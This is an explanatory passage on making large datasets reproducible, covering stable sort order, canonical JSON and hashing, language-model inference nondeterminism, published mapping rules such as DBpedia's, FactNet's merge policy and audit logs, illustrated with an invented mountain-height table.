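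Row order can vary even without parallel processing. A program that lists the files in a folder may get them in a different order on another machine. Some programming languages also have collections with no fixed order. Reproducible Builds' *Stable order for outputs* gives the example of Rust's `HashMap`, which programmers can often replace with the sorted `BTreeMap`.

Sorting works only if everyone sorts by the same rule. In September 2025 a Debian developer asked for help with duperemove, a program that came out differently in two test builds. Lamb (2025), in *Need Help with duperemove in Debian*, found that the builds sorted underscores differently. One used an Estonian locale, which puts underscores after letters, and the other used the "C" locale, which puts them before lowercase letters. This reversed the order of `file_scan.o` and `filerec.o`, and of their contents in the finished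 program. Reproducible Builds' *Locales* recommends the C locale for sorting because it sorts by byte value and is always available. The resulting order is the same everywhere, though it can look odd because "Zebra" comes before "apple".

The Estonian setting was deliberate, as the test tool, reprotest, builds a package twice and changes the environment between builds to expose this kind of fault. The researcher could do the same before publishing the table, by running the program once with one process in a British locale and once with eight processes, an Estonian locale and a different time zone. Running it twice on the same laptop with the same settings would miss many of the problems in the table.

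A seed may not be enough to repeat a random sample. If several processes draw numbers from the same generator, which mountain gets which number depends on the order in which the processes draw them. The researcher could instead compute a hash from each mountain's page number and keep the mountain if the hash is even. Processing the mountains in a different order, or adding or removing other mountains, then doesn't change whether a given mountain is kept.

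Floating-point numbers are a computer's usual way of storing decimals, with a limited number of digits. Because the computer rounds after each addition, the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example, where 1e20 means a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

On the first line, the 0.1 is lost to rounding because the other number is so much larger. Thinking Machines, an AI company, added the same eight numbers in random order 10,000 times and got 102 different totals. All were extremely close to the true answer of zero, but even a difference in the last digit changes a file's hash.

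Rounding to the nearest metre removes nearly all such differences. The exceptions are heights almost exactly halfway between two whole metres, where the rounding rule also matters. Python 2 rounded 2,500.5 up to 2,501, while Python 3 rounds it to the nearest even number, 2,500. A researcher who updated Python without changing the program could therefore get a different height.

Archives such as zip and tar files are a common reason that identical tables have different hashes. Reproducible Builds' *Archive metadata* explains that most formats store when each file last changed, and some also store its owner and permissions. GNU's tar manual lists options that omit or standardise these details. Compression can also vary. The tar output of Git's `git archive` command is usually stable, but the output of its built-in compression is not. The simplest precaution is to also publish a hash of the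 uncompressed table, as the manifest for the mountain table does.

Reproducible Builds also tells developers, in a half-joking list of commandments, to ignore the processor's abilities. A program that picks the fastest method for each machine may add numbers in a different order from one machine to another.

### One spelling for each record

The same record can be correct in many spellings, and each spelling has a different hash. A *canonical form* is a set of rules that leaves only one. Suppose the researcher adds the local name of Keld Peak, "Kéld", along with the method and year of the survey. One computer writes this record in JSON:

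```json
{"name": "K\u00e9ld", "height_m": 2804.0,
 "qualifiers": [["method", "GPS"], ["year", "2019"]]}
```

Another computer writes this:

```json
{"height_m": 2804, "name": "Ke\u0301ld",
 "qualifiers": [["year", "2019"], ["method", "GPS"]]}
```

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has two ways to write "é". The first record has a single character, 00E9. The second has an ordinary "e" followed by 0301, an accent that attaches itself to the letter before it. They look the same on a screen. A program can turn both records into one string in five steps:

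1. It reads the JSON and replaces codes such as `\u00e9` with the characters they stand for.
2. It converts all text to *Normalization Form C* (NFC), which combines the "e" and the accent into a single "é".
3. It sorts the qualifiers by name, and by value where the names are the same.
4. It sorts the field names, removes unnecessary spaces and writes each number in a standard way, so 2804.0 becomes 2804.
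5. It saves the characters as bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text.

Both records are now the same:

```json
{"height_m":2804,"name":"Kéld","qualifiers":[["method","GPS"],["year","2019"]]}
```

The last two steps follow a published specification, RFC 8785, *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman. It deliberately excludes the Unicode and qualifier steps. It requires programs to leave text unchanged and keep every list in its original order, because order sometimes matters, as in a pair of map coordinates. Dataset makers who adopt only RFC 8785 would still get two different hashes for Keld Peak.

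Shen and colleagues use all these steps for FactNet. They follow RFC 8785, convert text such as page titles to NFC, and sort a statement's qualifiers by property number and then by value. However, they describe sorting field names by Unicode number, while Rundgren and colleagues' specification sorts them by UTF-16 code units. The results differ only for names with rare characters such as emoji, so this shouldn't affect FactNet, whose field names are in plain English letters.

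Long numbers could be more of a problem. RFC 8785 treats numbers as floating-point, so 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333. Rundgren and colleagues advise storing numbers as text if they need more digits. Shen and colleagues keep quantities and coordinates as high-precision decimals, but don't specify whether the JSON stores these as text or numbers. Someone who wrote a new program from their paper could guess wrong and get different hashes for a few very precise values.

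A canonical form removes only differences in spelling, so it would treat 9,200 feet and 2,804 metres as different values unless a separate rule converted the units first.

### FactNet's identifiers

FactNet's statements keep the identifiers they have in Wikidata. For other records, the full formula, with its separators and the canonical form, is:

identifier = SHA1(*type* ‖ 0x1F ‖ *build_id* ‖ 0x1F ‖ *canonical record*)

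The code 0x1F stands for an invisible character that separates the parts. Without it, type "fact" in build "sense1" would give the same string as type "factsense" in build "1". Shen and colleagues chose SHA-1 because it is fast and they don't expect anyone to forge the identifiers. An accidental match between two records is extremely unlikely.

The build identifier changes with each snapshot, so someone who compared these identifiers in two builds would find no matches and might conclude that the whole dataset had changed. Shen and colleagues do this on purpose, to separate records from builds with incompatible rules. This prevents accidental mixing, but it also makes harmless comparisons harder. It may also be awkward for the small update packages they plan, because if each update counted as a new build, even unchanged records would need new identifiers.

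Users can match statements across two builds by their Wikidata identifiers. Each statement also has a `claim_hash`, a SHA-256 hash of its subject, property, standardised value and standardised qualifiers, but not the build identifier. If a statement has the same Wikidata identifier in both builds but a different claim hash, an editor has probably changed its value or qualifiers. If an editor deletes a statement and enters it again, its Wikidata identifier changes but its claim hash doesn't. Comparing claim hashes works only if both builds use the same rules for standardising values. For links to Wikipedia, users can compare the statement, page and revision numbers and the position on the page.

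The paper gives two conflicting definitions of the identifier for a *FactSynset*, FactNet's term for a group of statements that express the same fact. In Appendix B.3, the identifier has the same form as those of other records and includes the build identifier, so it would change with every snapshot. In Appendix B.5, it is a hash of the group's subject, property, value and qualifiers together with the version of the merging rules, so it would stay the same across snapshots until the rules changed.

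The B.5 version seems better because it keeps incompatible rules apart without making every unchanged fact look new. But anyone rebuilding the dataset needs to know which version the program uses. They could find out by taking one group from the released files, computing its identifier both ways and seeing which result matches.

The build identifier also affects *FactNet-Bench*, a collection of tests that Shen and colleagues made from FactNet. To split the facts into training and test sets, the program hashes the build identifier together with each group's identifier, turns the first four bytes into a number and divides it by 100. Remainders from 0 to 79 go to training, 80 to 89 to development (for tuning a model) and 90 to 99 to testing. Anyone can repeat the split exactly because it uses no random generator. But a new build identifier effectively reshuffles the facts. If someone trained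 a model on one build and tested it on the next, about 80% of the new test set's facts that were also in the old build would have been assigned to training the first time, so the model's score could reflect memory more than ability.

### Ties, files and sentences in FactNet

The program chooses one statement to represent each group. It prefers the statement that Wikidata's editors have ranked highest, then the one with the most references, then the one with the latest edit. If there is still a tie, it picks the statement with the lowest identifier. This last rule is arbitrary, but it always selects exactly one statement because no two have the same identifier.

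Each group also has a representative mention in each language. To choose it, the program prefers infobox fields to table cells, and table cells to sentences. It then prefers links to matching text. It breaks remaining ties by a confidence score and by "pointer stability", a term Shen and colleagues use but don't define. Mentions could still tie on both measures, so the published rule may not always select just one.

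A similar gap appears when the program finds several matches in the same place. In the main text, Shen and colleagues rank links above infobox fields, but in the appendix they rank matches in infoboxes and tables above links. Someone rebuilding the dataset would have to check the code for the real order.

To assign records to files, the program applies another hash formula to each identifier, divides the result by the number of files and uses the remainder as the file number. It then sorts the records in each file by identifier. Many computers can work at once without affecting the result, because no record's place depends on when its computer finished. Besides the seed, a rebuilder would need the number of files and the name of the hash formula, which the paper describes only as a "seeded 64-bit hash function". FactNet is available in JSON and in Parquet, a compressed table format. Parquet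 files usually identify the software that wrote them, so a library update could change every Parquet file even if the facts stayed the same.

Splitting text into sentences is probably the hardest step to repeat, and it caused trouble for T-REx. If a new version of the splitter treated the full stop in "Mt. Orrel" as the end of a sentence, a pointer to the fourth sentence of the page could lead to what was previously the third.

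The language packs, one JSON file for each edition of Wikipedia, are meant to prevent this. Each pack lists the splitting program and its exact version, the punctuation that can end a sentence, exceptions such as abbreviations, and the brackets and quotation marks whose contents shouldn't be split. The splitter uses fixed rules for 246 languages and Stanza, a language-processing library with trained models, for the other 70. The packs for those 70 also include a hash of the model file. The program runs Stanza without a graphics processor and one task at a time, which is slower but avoids most differences in floating-point arithmetic. In Shen and colleagues' own test, more than 99% of pointers led back to exactly the same text.

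The packs also set the Unicode form of the text. Rebuilders should be careful with this setting, because Shen and colleagues use NFC for the text that pointers refer to but give NFKC as the example in their outline of a language pack. NFKC also replaces special characters with plainer ones. It turns "½" from one character into three, which would shift everything after it by two characters.

### Steps that use a language model

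FactNet avoids language models in its construction, but many other datasets use them to write or label records. Suppose the researcher uses a language model to read each mountain's article and label the mountain "walk" or "climb". The model scores every possible next token and then selects one. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the selection is. At temperature zero the model always selects the highest-scoring token, so the same question should always get the same answer.

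In practice, the same input often doesn't give the same output. Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

A server usually handles requests from several people together in a *batch*, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software splits up its long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding and therefore the scores. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny change can put the other one first, and everything the model writes after that point may be different. People often blame the thousands of small calculations that a graphics processor does at once, which may finish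 in a different order each time, but Thinking Machines found that this isn't the main cause. When they multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical.

Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the new version took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers, though the company had not tried very hard to make it fast.

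Even this might not help the stranger, who probably has different hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and version of the GPUs, like the batch size, can change a model's answers. The effect was especially strong in reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering, because a small early difference can change the steps that follow.

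One-word labels are probably safer than long answers because the model has fewer chances to diverge from its earlier output. The researcher might never see a label change with four mountains, but among a billion records, some would almost certainly have two labels with nearly equal scores, and those labels could change between runs.

If a company hosts the model, the stranger may not be able to run it. Companies retire old models partly to free hardware for newer ones. In January 2024, for instance, OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003, which many researchers had used. A company may also update a model without changing its name. An open model is safer because the researcher can save the model file and put its hash in the manifest. Even so, nobody can check a model by reading it, as they could a table of units. Notes from a session on defining a reproducible build, in Reproducible Builds' *Collaborative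 Working Sessions*, include a suggestion to require inputs that people can verify. A trained model would not easily meet that requirement.

The usual remedy is to save the model's answers, as RXSynth did where possible, and treat them as another input. The researcher would publish a file with each question, the exact answer, the model's name and version, the settings and the date, and list the file's hash in the manifest. The stranger could then repeat every later step, such as sorting the labels and adding them to the table, and get the same result byte-for-byte.

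The labelling would still not be repeatable. The stranger couldn't confirm that the answers came from the model, or that the researcher hadn't run it three times and kept the set they liked best. The stranger also couldn't be sure of labelling a fifth mountain in the same way. The researcher could help by labelling a sample several times and publishing how often the labels changed.

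## Publishing the schema and the mapping rules

Even a program that always gives the same output doesn't help others rebuild a dataset much if it reads its most important choices from unpublished files. For example, a program that collects mountain heights might look up each infobox field in `height_fields.csv`, convert the value using `units.json` and round it according to `settings.json`. Programmers often keep such tables separate from the code so that someone who reads German but not Python can correct a German field name. But if the researcher publishes only the code, readers can't tell which fields count as heights.

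Someone rebuilding the dataset from its manifest also needs the *schema*, which defines the dataset's record types, fields and permitted values, and the *mapping resources*, the tables or rule files that map the source's fields to the dataset's.

### What a schema should specify

Suppose the researcher adds the German Wikipedia to the mountain table, with one row for each mountain in each edition. The new schema might look like this:

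```json
{
  "schema_version": "2.0.0",
  "key": ["mountain", "edition"],
  "fields": {
    "mountain": { "type": "text" },
    "edition": { "type": "text", "allowed": ["en", "de"] },
    "height_m": {
      "type": "whole number",
      "meaning": "metres above sea level",
      "if_missing": "leave empty"
    }
  }
}
```

The meaning matters as much as the type, because a mountain's height above sea level is different from its height above the surrounding land.

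A *key* is a field or combination of fields whose value is different in every row. The mountain's name was enough for the old table, but Keld Peak now has two rows, so the key has to include the edition. A program that still used only the name might overwrite one row with the other. The version number therefore goes up to 2.0.0, to warn users that programs written for the old table may no longer work.

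Missing values need a rule because people record them in different ways. If the researcher entered a fifth mountain of unknown height as 0, the mean height in the original table would fall from 2,677 metres to 2,142. Wikidata has two kinds of missing value. A mountain that nobody has climbed has no date of first ascent, while one climbed in a forgotten year has an unknown date. In FactNet, Shen and colleagues use reserved codes for both cases so that programs don't process them as ordinary values.

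The schema should be a file that programs can read, because descriptions in a paper easily become inconsistent. In the FactNet paper, the identifier for a link to Wikipedia is `factsense_id` in one place and `sense_id` in another. The confidence score can reach 1.0 in the table of fields, but its formula gives at most 0.95. The table also includes a field for the evidence text, which the standard release omits. A program that reads FactNet should follow the released schema files rather than the paper.

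### One mountain in two editions

The schema defines the finished table, but not how the program gets there from an infobox. Suppose the English infobox has separate fields for metres and feet, while the German one has a single field called `Höhe`. The researcher's mapping might be:

| Edition | Template | Field | Column in the dataset | Unit | Thousands separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Mountain | `elevation_m` | `height_m` | Metre | Comma |
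| English | Mountain | `elevation_ft` | `height_m` | Foot | Comma |
| German | Mountain | `Höhe` | `height_m` | Metre | Full stop |

The mapping includes the template because the same field name can have different meanings. A field called `height` might refer to a building in one infobox and a basketball player in another. The mapping includes the separator because Germans often write 2,914 as 2.914, which a program that expects English number formatting would read as just under three metres. If a page could give a height in both metres and feet, the researcher would also need a rule about which to use.

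Suppose the stranger has the code but not the mapping, and guesses that every field whose name starts with "elevation" is a height in metres. The table compares the results, and its last column shows what happens if the researcher keeps the mapping but rounds to one decimal place.

| Mountain and edition | Infobox | With the mapping | Without it | With the mapping and one decimal place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
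| Mount Orrel, English | `elevation_m = 2914` | 2,914 | 2,914 | 2,914.0 |
| Mount Orrel, German | `Höhe = 2.914` | 2,914 | No row | 2,914.0 |
| Keld Peak, English | `elevation_ft = 9200` | 2,804 | 9,200 | 2,804.2 |
| Keld Peak, German | `Höhe = 2.804` | 2,804 | No row | 2,804.0 |

Without the mapping rules, someone rebuilding the dataset loses the German rows and reads Keld Peak's height in feet as metres, which makes it taller than Everest. That error is easy to spot, but the same error on a 6,000-foot mountain could go unnoticed because 6,000 metres is a plausible height.

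The two editions agree on Keld Peak's height when it is rounded to whole metres, but not when it is rounded to one decimal place. If the researcher combined equal heights into one row, whether Keld Peak had one height or two would depend on the rounding rule. Rounding to the nearest ten metres would also make the editions agree, but it would combine 2,804 with 2,796, which might come from a different survey.

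### DBpedia's public mappings

DBpedia, which has been turning Wikipedia into a public database since 2007, has had to decide how to represent thousands of infobox fields. According to *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of large databases of facts, the project drew up a small set of classes in 2009, based on the most common infobox templates. Its team then mapped template fields to properties by hand. They also kept the raw fields from every infobox, because the mappings covered only some of them.

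Working on their own, the DBpedia team had managed to map only a small subset of Wikipedia's infoboxes, and only some of the fields in those. In March 2010 Bizer, one of DBpedia's founders, announced a public wiki where users could edit the mappings. The wiki contained all the current mappings, the definitions of DBpedia's classes and properties (its *ontology*), and instructions for changing both. Volunteers in different countries later mapped the infoboxes of other language editions to the same ontology.

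Each template has its own mapping page. A simplified one for the mountain infobox might contain:

```
{{TemplateMapping
| mapToClass = Mountain
| mappings =
  {{PropertyMapping
  | templateProperty = elevation_ft
  | ontologyProperty = elevation
  | unit = foot }}
}}
```

DBpedia's program reads this page, treats every article with that template as a mountain, converts the number in `elevation_ft` from feet, and saves it as the mountain's elevation.

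DBpedia later added Wikidata as a source, with its own mappings. *Wikidata through the Eyes of DBpedia* (2015) distinguishes *schema mappings*, which match a Wikidata property to a DBpedia one, from *value transformation mappings*, which change the form of the value. During extraction, the program checks whether each value is the kind the property requires, either a plain value or a link to another item. It saves the rejected values so that mapping editors can look for mistakes. This check would catch a link in place of a height, but not feet in place of metres, since both are plain numbers.

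The mappings also change, because anyone can edit them. If a volunteer corrected the unit for `elevation_ft` on 10 March, builds on 9 and 11 March could give different heights from the same Wikipedia dump. Edits on Wikipedia can also break an unchanged mapping. If editors renamed the field to `height_ft`, the program would no longer find it.

DBpedia deals with this partly through dated releases, and says that each release of the ontology corresponds to a new release of the data. For years these releases were large and slow, and *The New DBpedia Release Cycle* (Hofer, Hellmann et al., 2020) reports that the core team failed to produce any for almost three years, from 2017 to 2019. Since February 2020 the team has published most of the data monthly in separate groups, including one for everything extracted using the mappings and another for the ontology. Every dataset has a date in its identifier,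 such as `mappings/instance-types/2020.04.01`, and most link to the part of the code that produced them. The configuration files are public.

The "mappings" group contains the output of the mapping rules, not the rules themselves. To repeat the April 2020 build, an outsider would also need the mapping pages as they were when the program read them. The outsider should be able to recover those versions from the wiki's page histories, but only if they know exactly when the program read the pages. It would be safer to save a copy of the rules with every release and put its hash in a manifest.

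Between October 2016 and April 2020, the data extracted with the mappings grew from 730 million to 1.08 billion facts. New mappings, new Wikipedia articles and changes to the program could all have contributed, and Hofer and colleagues note that the settings also affect the totals. Someone with the old mappings could run them on the new dump to separate these causes.

### When FactNet treats two statements as one

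FactNet needs mappings to find facts in infoboxes, but it also needs rules about which facts are the same. Shen and colleagues put these into a *normalization policy*, a file with default rules for each type of value, exceptions for particular properties, and lists of the properties for which the program may discard detail. The program uses the policy to give each Wikidata statement an *aggregation key*:

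key = subject ‖ property ‖ normalized value ‖ normalized qualifiers

Statements with the same key go into the same group, or FactSynset.

By default the policy is cautious. The program removes stray spaces and standardises accented letters, but it doesn't convert units, round coordinates, shorten dates or ignore capital letters. Suppose Wikidata had four statements about the elevation of Keld Peak:

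| Statement | Value and qualifiers in the default key | In the key if the policy allows unit conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 9,200 ft | 9,200 ft | 2,804.16 m |
| 2,804.16 m | 2,804.16 m | 2,804.16 m |
| 2,804 m | 2,804 m | 2,804 m |
| 9,200 ft, surveyed in 2019 | 9,200 ft, 2019 | 2,804.16 m, 2019 |

By default these make four groups. Unit conversion merges the first two, leaving three. The statement of 2,804 metres stays separate, even though an editor probably got that figure by converting 9,200 feet and rounding. The statement with a survey date also stays separate because its qualifiers are different.

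Shen and colleagues call a merge *strict* if it loses no information and *relaxed* if it does, or if it depends on a conversion like this one. The most common relaxation is shortening dates (41%), followed by unit conversion (23%). Shortening a date to its month would match "3 June 1951" with "June 1951", but also with "17 June 1951", a different date. The program attaches a reason to every relaxed merge, so users can filter these merges out.

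Relaxed merges affect 1.3% of FactNet's groups, or about 20 million. The share is low partly because 90.4% of the groups contain a single statement and so involve no merging. Among groups with two or more statements, about 13% include a relaxed merge.

Shen and colleagues checked 1,000 strict merges and 1,000 relaxed ones to find out how often the rules combine different facts. The false-merge rate was 0.5% for strict merges (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 1.1%) and 1.7% for relaxed ones (1.1% to 2.6%). These estimates are fairly rough, but relaxed merges are very likely riskier. Strict merges may still account for more of the errors because there are so many more of them. If the strict rate applies to the 130 million or so groups that have several statements and aren't relaxed merges, about 650,000 of them are wrong, compared with about 340,000 relaxed merges.

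A cautious merging policy can also leave the same fact in two groups. FactNet flags a possible conflict when a property that should have only one value has two. In a sample of 500 such flags, 74.2% were real conflicts, but 18.6% were only differences in detail, such as a year in one place and a full date in another. More relaxed merging would remove some of these false alarms but create some false merges. Neither policy is right for every use, so outsiders need to know which one the makers chose.

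Another released file, the *property-relation map*, contains rules for linking groups to each other. Each row matches a Wikidata property to a type of relation and lists the conditions under which it applies. For instance, a row could link Keld Peak to a country using the facts that the peak belongs to a mountain range and the range is in that country. The program follows at most two such steps and records the rule and path for each link, so users can remove all the links made by a rule they distrust. In a check of 3,000 links, accuracy fell with path length, from 95.3% for direct links, which don't use the map, to 91.8% for one-step links and 88.2% for two-step links.

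### Missing rows in FactNet's infobox mappings

If a mapping has no row for a language's height field, the program finds no heights in that language's infoboxes, however good its code is. Shen and colleagues examined 300 facts that FactNet had failed to link to Wikipedia and put 28% of the failures down to such gaps. The share was higher in smaller editions:

| Articles in the edition | Number of languages | Failures due to mapping gaps |
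|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 71 | 19% |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 94 | 32% |
| Fewer than 10,000 | 151 | 41% |
| All | 316 | 28% |

The sample has only 300 facts, so the figures for each size of edition can't be very precise. They may also depend on the categories used. In a separate audit of 500 unmatched facts, annotators found that 24% were on the page after all, and the causes they recorded for these misses don't include mapping gaps. They attributed 46% of the misses to unexpected wording and 29% to evidence in parts of the page that the program doesn't search. Still, the pattern in the table is plausible, because fewer people know a small edition's templates and its infoboxes are less standardised.

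Mapping gaps are probably the easiest of these failures to repair, because one new row works on every page that uses the same template. Recognising a fact in unexpected wording requires a better program, for which Shen and colleagues suggest small language models. A Welsh speaker could add a missing mapping row without knowing how the rest of FactNet works, much as DBpedia's volunteers did for their own languages, but only if the mapping is public.

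### Does publishing a judgement make it any better?

A published mapping lets other people repeat a judgement, but it doesn't make the judgement right. Suppose ice covers the top of Mount Orrel, and the mountain's infobox gives separate heights for the ice and the rock. If the researcher maps the ice height to `height_m`, everyone who rebuilds the table will get that height. Ten matching tables could then look like ten independent confirmations, even though they all come from one person's decision.

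The usual reply is that others can inspect a published rule and replace it. A geologist could change the row to use the rock and run the program again on the same dump. Since nothing else has changed, any difference between the two tables shows how much the choice matters. If the rule were unpublished, the geologist might not know there had been a choice.

There may also be no single right mapping. Daga, Tamma and Payne (2026), in *Knowledge Graph Re-engineering Along the Ontological Continuum*, argue that different communities and tasks need different representations of knowledge. A climber, for example, may well want the height of the ice. On this view, being able to replace a rule is useful even when the original isn't a mistake.

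Daga and colleagues also warn that adapting one group's data for another still takes a lot of work and breaks easily, which weakens the reply for large datasets. Changing a row and rebuilding the mountain table takes minutes, but a new merging policy for FactNet would mean regrouping 1.7 billion statements. DBpedia's team partly solved a similar problem with their code. Reproducing an error used to require a full extraction, which took weeks, so they now test changes in minutes on a small sample of Wikipedia pages. FactNet's makers could publish a similar sample with their mappings, so that people could try a different rule before running a complete build.

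The mapping is hard to inspect because hardly anyone can read infobox fields in more than a few of FactNet's 316 languages, so a wrong row for a small Wikipedia edition could go unnoticed for years. The mapping could at least include a column showing who checked each row and when, so that readers know which rows nobody has checked.

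## Logging what the build kept, merged and dropped

A reader can work out from the published rules how the program should treat an infobox, but not what happened to a particular one. An *audit log* records what the build kept, merged, dropped or failed on, and why. Someone with the same dump, code and rules could recreate most of this log by running the program again. But if their table differs from the original, they need the original log to see where the two builds diverged. They also need it for decisions that no program can recreate, such as a person's choice to leave out a page.

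### Finding where two builds parted

*Provenance and data differencing for workflow reproducibility analysis* (Missier, Woodman and colleagues, 2014) describes PDIFF, a program that compares the records of two runs of a workflow. Each record lists the data that every step used and produced. PDIFF goes through both records together and reports where they diverge. Users can supply their own test of whether two pieces of data count as the same, so that trivial differences in format can be ignored.

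Suppose the stranger's table gives Keld Peak as 2,800 metres instead of 2,804. If both logs show an input of 9,200 feet and a converted value of 2,804.16 metres, the error must be in the rounding, and the stranger does not need to check the dump or the unit table.

Good records can sometimes explain why results differ, without another run. Anderson, Lofstead and colleagues (2026), in *TRACEs*, put eight sets of DNA data from the bacterium *E. coli* through the same seven steps and found between 4 and 790 genetic variants. They used the saved records to trace this range to differences in the input data. Their system stores each record inside the output file it describes, because records in a separate database are easily lost when someone copies or archives the data.

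The researcher could do something similar by adding a column for the source revision of each height. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) shows what can happen without such a column. The final files of its training set don't show which source each row came from, so its makers can't give an exact breakdown by source, even for a subset of 323 rows. Dropped records need a separate log because they have no row in which to record an explanation.

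### What to put in an entry

A useful entry gives the input record, the rule, the rule's version, the outcome, the reason and the time. Suppose the snapshot of 1 March had also contained a page about Mount Varrow, a fictional mountain in a novel, and the researcher had excluded it by hand. The log might include these two entries:

```json
[
  {
    "entry": "keld-peak-height",
    "input": { "page": "Keld Peak", "revision": "REVISION NUMBER",
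               "field": "elevation_ft", "value": "9200" },
    "rule": "feet_to_metres",
    "rule_version": "HASH OF units.json",
    "outcome": "kept",
    "output": 2804,
    "reason": "UNIT_CONVERTED",
    "time": "2026-03-20T10:14:07Z"
  },
  {
    "entry": "mount-varrow-height",
    "input": { "page": "Mount Varrow", "revision": "REVISION NUMBER",
               "field": "elevation_m", "value": "4410" },
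    "rule": "manual_review",
    "rule_version": "guidelines 1.1",
    "outcome": "dropped",
    "reason": "FICTIONAL",
    "note": "The page describes the setting of a novel.",
    "decided_by": "reviewer-1",
    "time": "2026-03-20T11:02:40Z"
  }
]
```

The reason is a code from a fixed list, so a program can count how often each code occurs. The note gives any details the code leaves out. Anyone comparing two logs should ignore the times, which differ in every build.

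*Ten simple rules for non-visual, reproducible and accessible bioinformatics* (2026) includes a template for recording decisions in data analysis. The template requires an identifier that stays the same when the analysis is rerun, which is why the mountain entries have names instead of running numbers. It also includes the question behind the decision, such as which cells to keep, and the state of the data at the time, which in the worked example was 2,700 cells before any filtering.

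Decisions about what to include can also change. *RoboLineage* (2026), which covers data for training robots, keeps a history of when operators overrode earlier decisions, with links to the evidence. If the researcher decided to include Mount Varrow in the table after all, they should add a new entry after the old one rather than replace it.

*Med-CRAFT* (2025), a system for building medical question-and-answer datasets, logs each call to a language model with its settings and hashes of the input and output. It also logs reviewers' approvals, rejections and corrections. Anyone rebuilding such a dataset needs the model's saved answers as well as the hashes.

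A log that the makers keep themselves depends on their honesty and their backups. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) describes recording the rules for each analysis in a Git repository before running it. The paper notes that whoever controls a repository can set its dates, and reports that an accident destroyed part of this repository's history. Depositing a hash of the log with an outside archive at each stage would provide an independent date, but not a backup.

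### Making the counts add up

Every record that enters a stage of the build has to end up somewhere:

records in = records out + dropped + failed + merged away

Here "dropped" means a rule or a person excluded the record, and "failed" means the program couldn't process it. Suppose a larger build starts with 100 pages from the English and German Wikipedias and combines two rows if they give the same height for the same mountain.

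| Stage | In | Dropped | Failed | Merged away | Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the height | 100 | 12 with no height | 3 unreadable | 0 | 85 |
| Review by hand | 85 | 1 fictional | 0 | 0 | 84 |
| Combine the editions | 84 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 64 |
| Whole build | 100 | 13 | 3 | 20 | 64 |

Merging two rows removes one, so merging 20 pairs removes 20 rows. If someone else's rebuild has 61 rows and its tally shows six unreadable heights, the three missing rows were probably lost in the first stage. The entries for failed records would show which pages they were. Matching tallies are weaker evidence, because two builds could each drop 13 records but not the same 13.

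Rounded totals are of little use for checking a build's counts. FactNet has 1.40 billion groups with one statement, 110 million with two, 31 million with three to five, and 9 million with six or more. Counting the fewest possible statements in the larger groups gives a total of about 1.77 billion statements, but Shen and colleagues report 1.7 billion. Rounding may well explain the difference of nearly 70 million, but only exact counts could confirm it.

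### FactNet's reason codes

Many Wikidata statements are about something that has a Wikipedia page, but FactNet's program can't link them to any text there. It gives each of these statements a code:

| Code | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| `NO_MATCH_FOUND` | The page has text, but the program found no match | 58.4% |
| `NO_VALID_TEXT` | The page has no usable text, only a gallery for example | 22.1% |
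| `DATATYPE_MISMATCH` | A possible match had the wrong type of data, such as an unsuitable unit | 11.3% |
| `SCOPE_EXCLUDED` | The evidence was in a section that the program ignores, such as "See also" | 8.2% |

The codes help show what needs fixing. Wrong data types account for 19% of failures for quantities, such as heights, but only 7% for links to other items, such as birthplaces. Better unit rules would therefore help quantities more than links. The codes also follow fixed rules, so a rebuild from the same dumps should produce the same count for each code.

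A page that the program couldn't retrieve, perhaps because the link led to a disambiguation page, doesn't clearly fit any of the four codes. Such cases are common in Wikipedia editions with fewer than 10,000 articles. For every 100 facts with a linked page in those editions, the program retrieved the page for 89, found usable text for 82 and matched 36. By Shen and colleagues' own figures, then, matching lost 46 facts and the two earlier stages lost 18, yet they name missing pages and text as the main cause of loss in these editions. A reader can catch a mistake like this when the counts for each stage are reported.

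FactNet also records the reasons for its relaxed merges as codes, such as `UNIT_CONVERT` and `TIME_PRECISION_RELAX`, which marks a shortened date. Each group lists its original statements, so users can undo a merge they disagree with.

### COSMI Hub: a published table without its log

COSMI Hub is a dataset of infrastructures, services, networks and policies for open science, the movement to make research freely available. *A curated global dataset of open science initiatives and policies* (Maddi, Simard and Dorsch, 2026) describes the release of 8 October 2026, a single table with 1,186 records and 71 columns.

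People made most of the decisions behind the dataset. The team started with 96 entries from an existing directory, then looked for candidates in other directories, official websites and policy reports, and took suggestions from the community. They checked each candidate's identity and purpose, merged duplicates and coded the topics. At first they gave each initiative one main topic, but many were active in several areas, so they switched to ten separate topic columns.

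Maddi and colleagues published the table with an MD5 hash, but not the source registries, candidate lists, audit worksheets or log of coding decisions. This limits what readers can check:

| Check | Can readers repeat it? |
|---|---|
| Their file matches the archived one | Yes, with the hash |
| There are 1,186 records, each with its own identifier | Yes |
| The operating status of 724 records is unknown | Yes |
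| A topic code is correct | Only by consulting the sources again, and some have changed without a public history |
| The team rejected the right candidates | No, because there is no list of them |
| The team merged only true duplicates | No, because there is no full record of the merges |
| Two people would code a record the same way | No, because the team didn't systematically code records twice |

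Publishing the worksheets wouldn't solve the last problem, since they can't contain judgements that nobody made, but it might explain a small discrepancy in the identifier counts. The team's project records list 121 identifiers from ROR, a registry of research organisations, and 388 from Wikidata. Subtracting the blanks from the 1,186 records leaves 120 for ROR and 385 for Wikidata. The team may have removed four bad matches or merged some records, but readers can't tell which.

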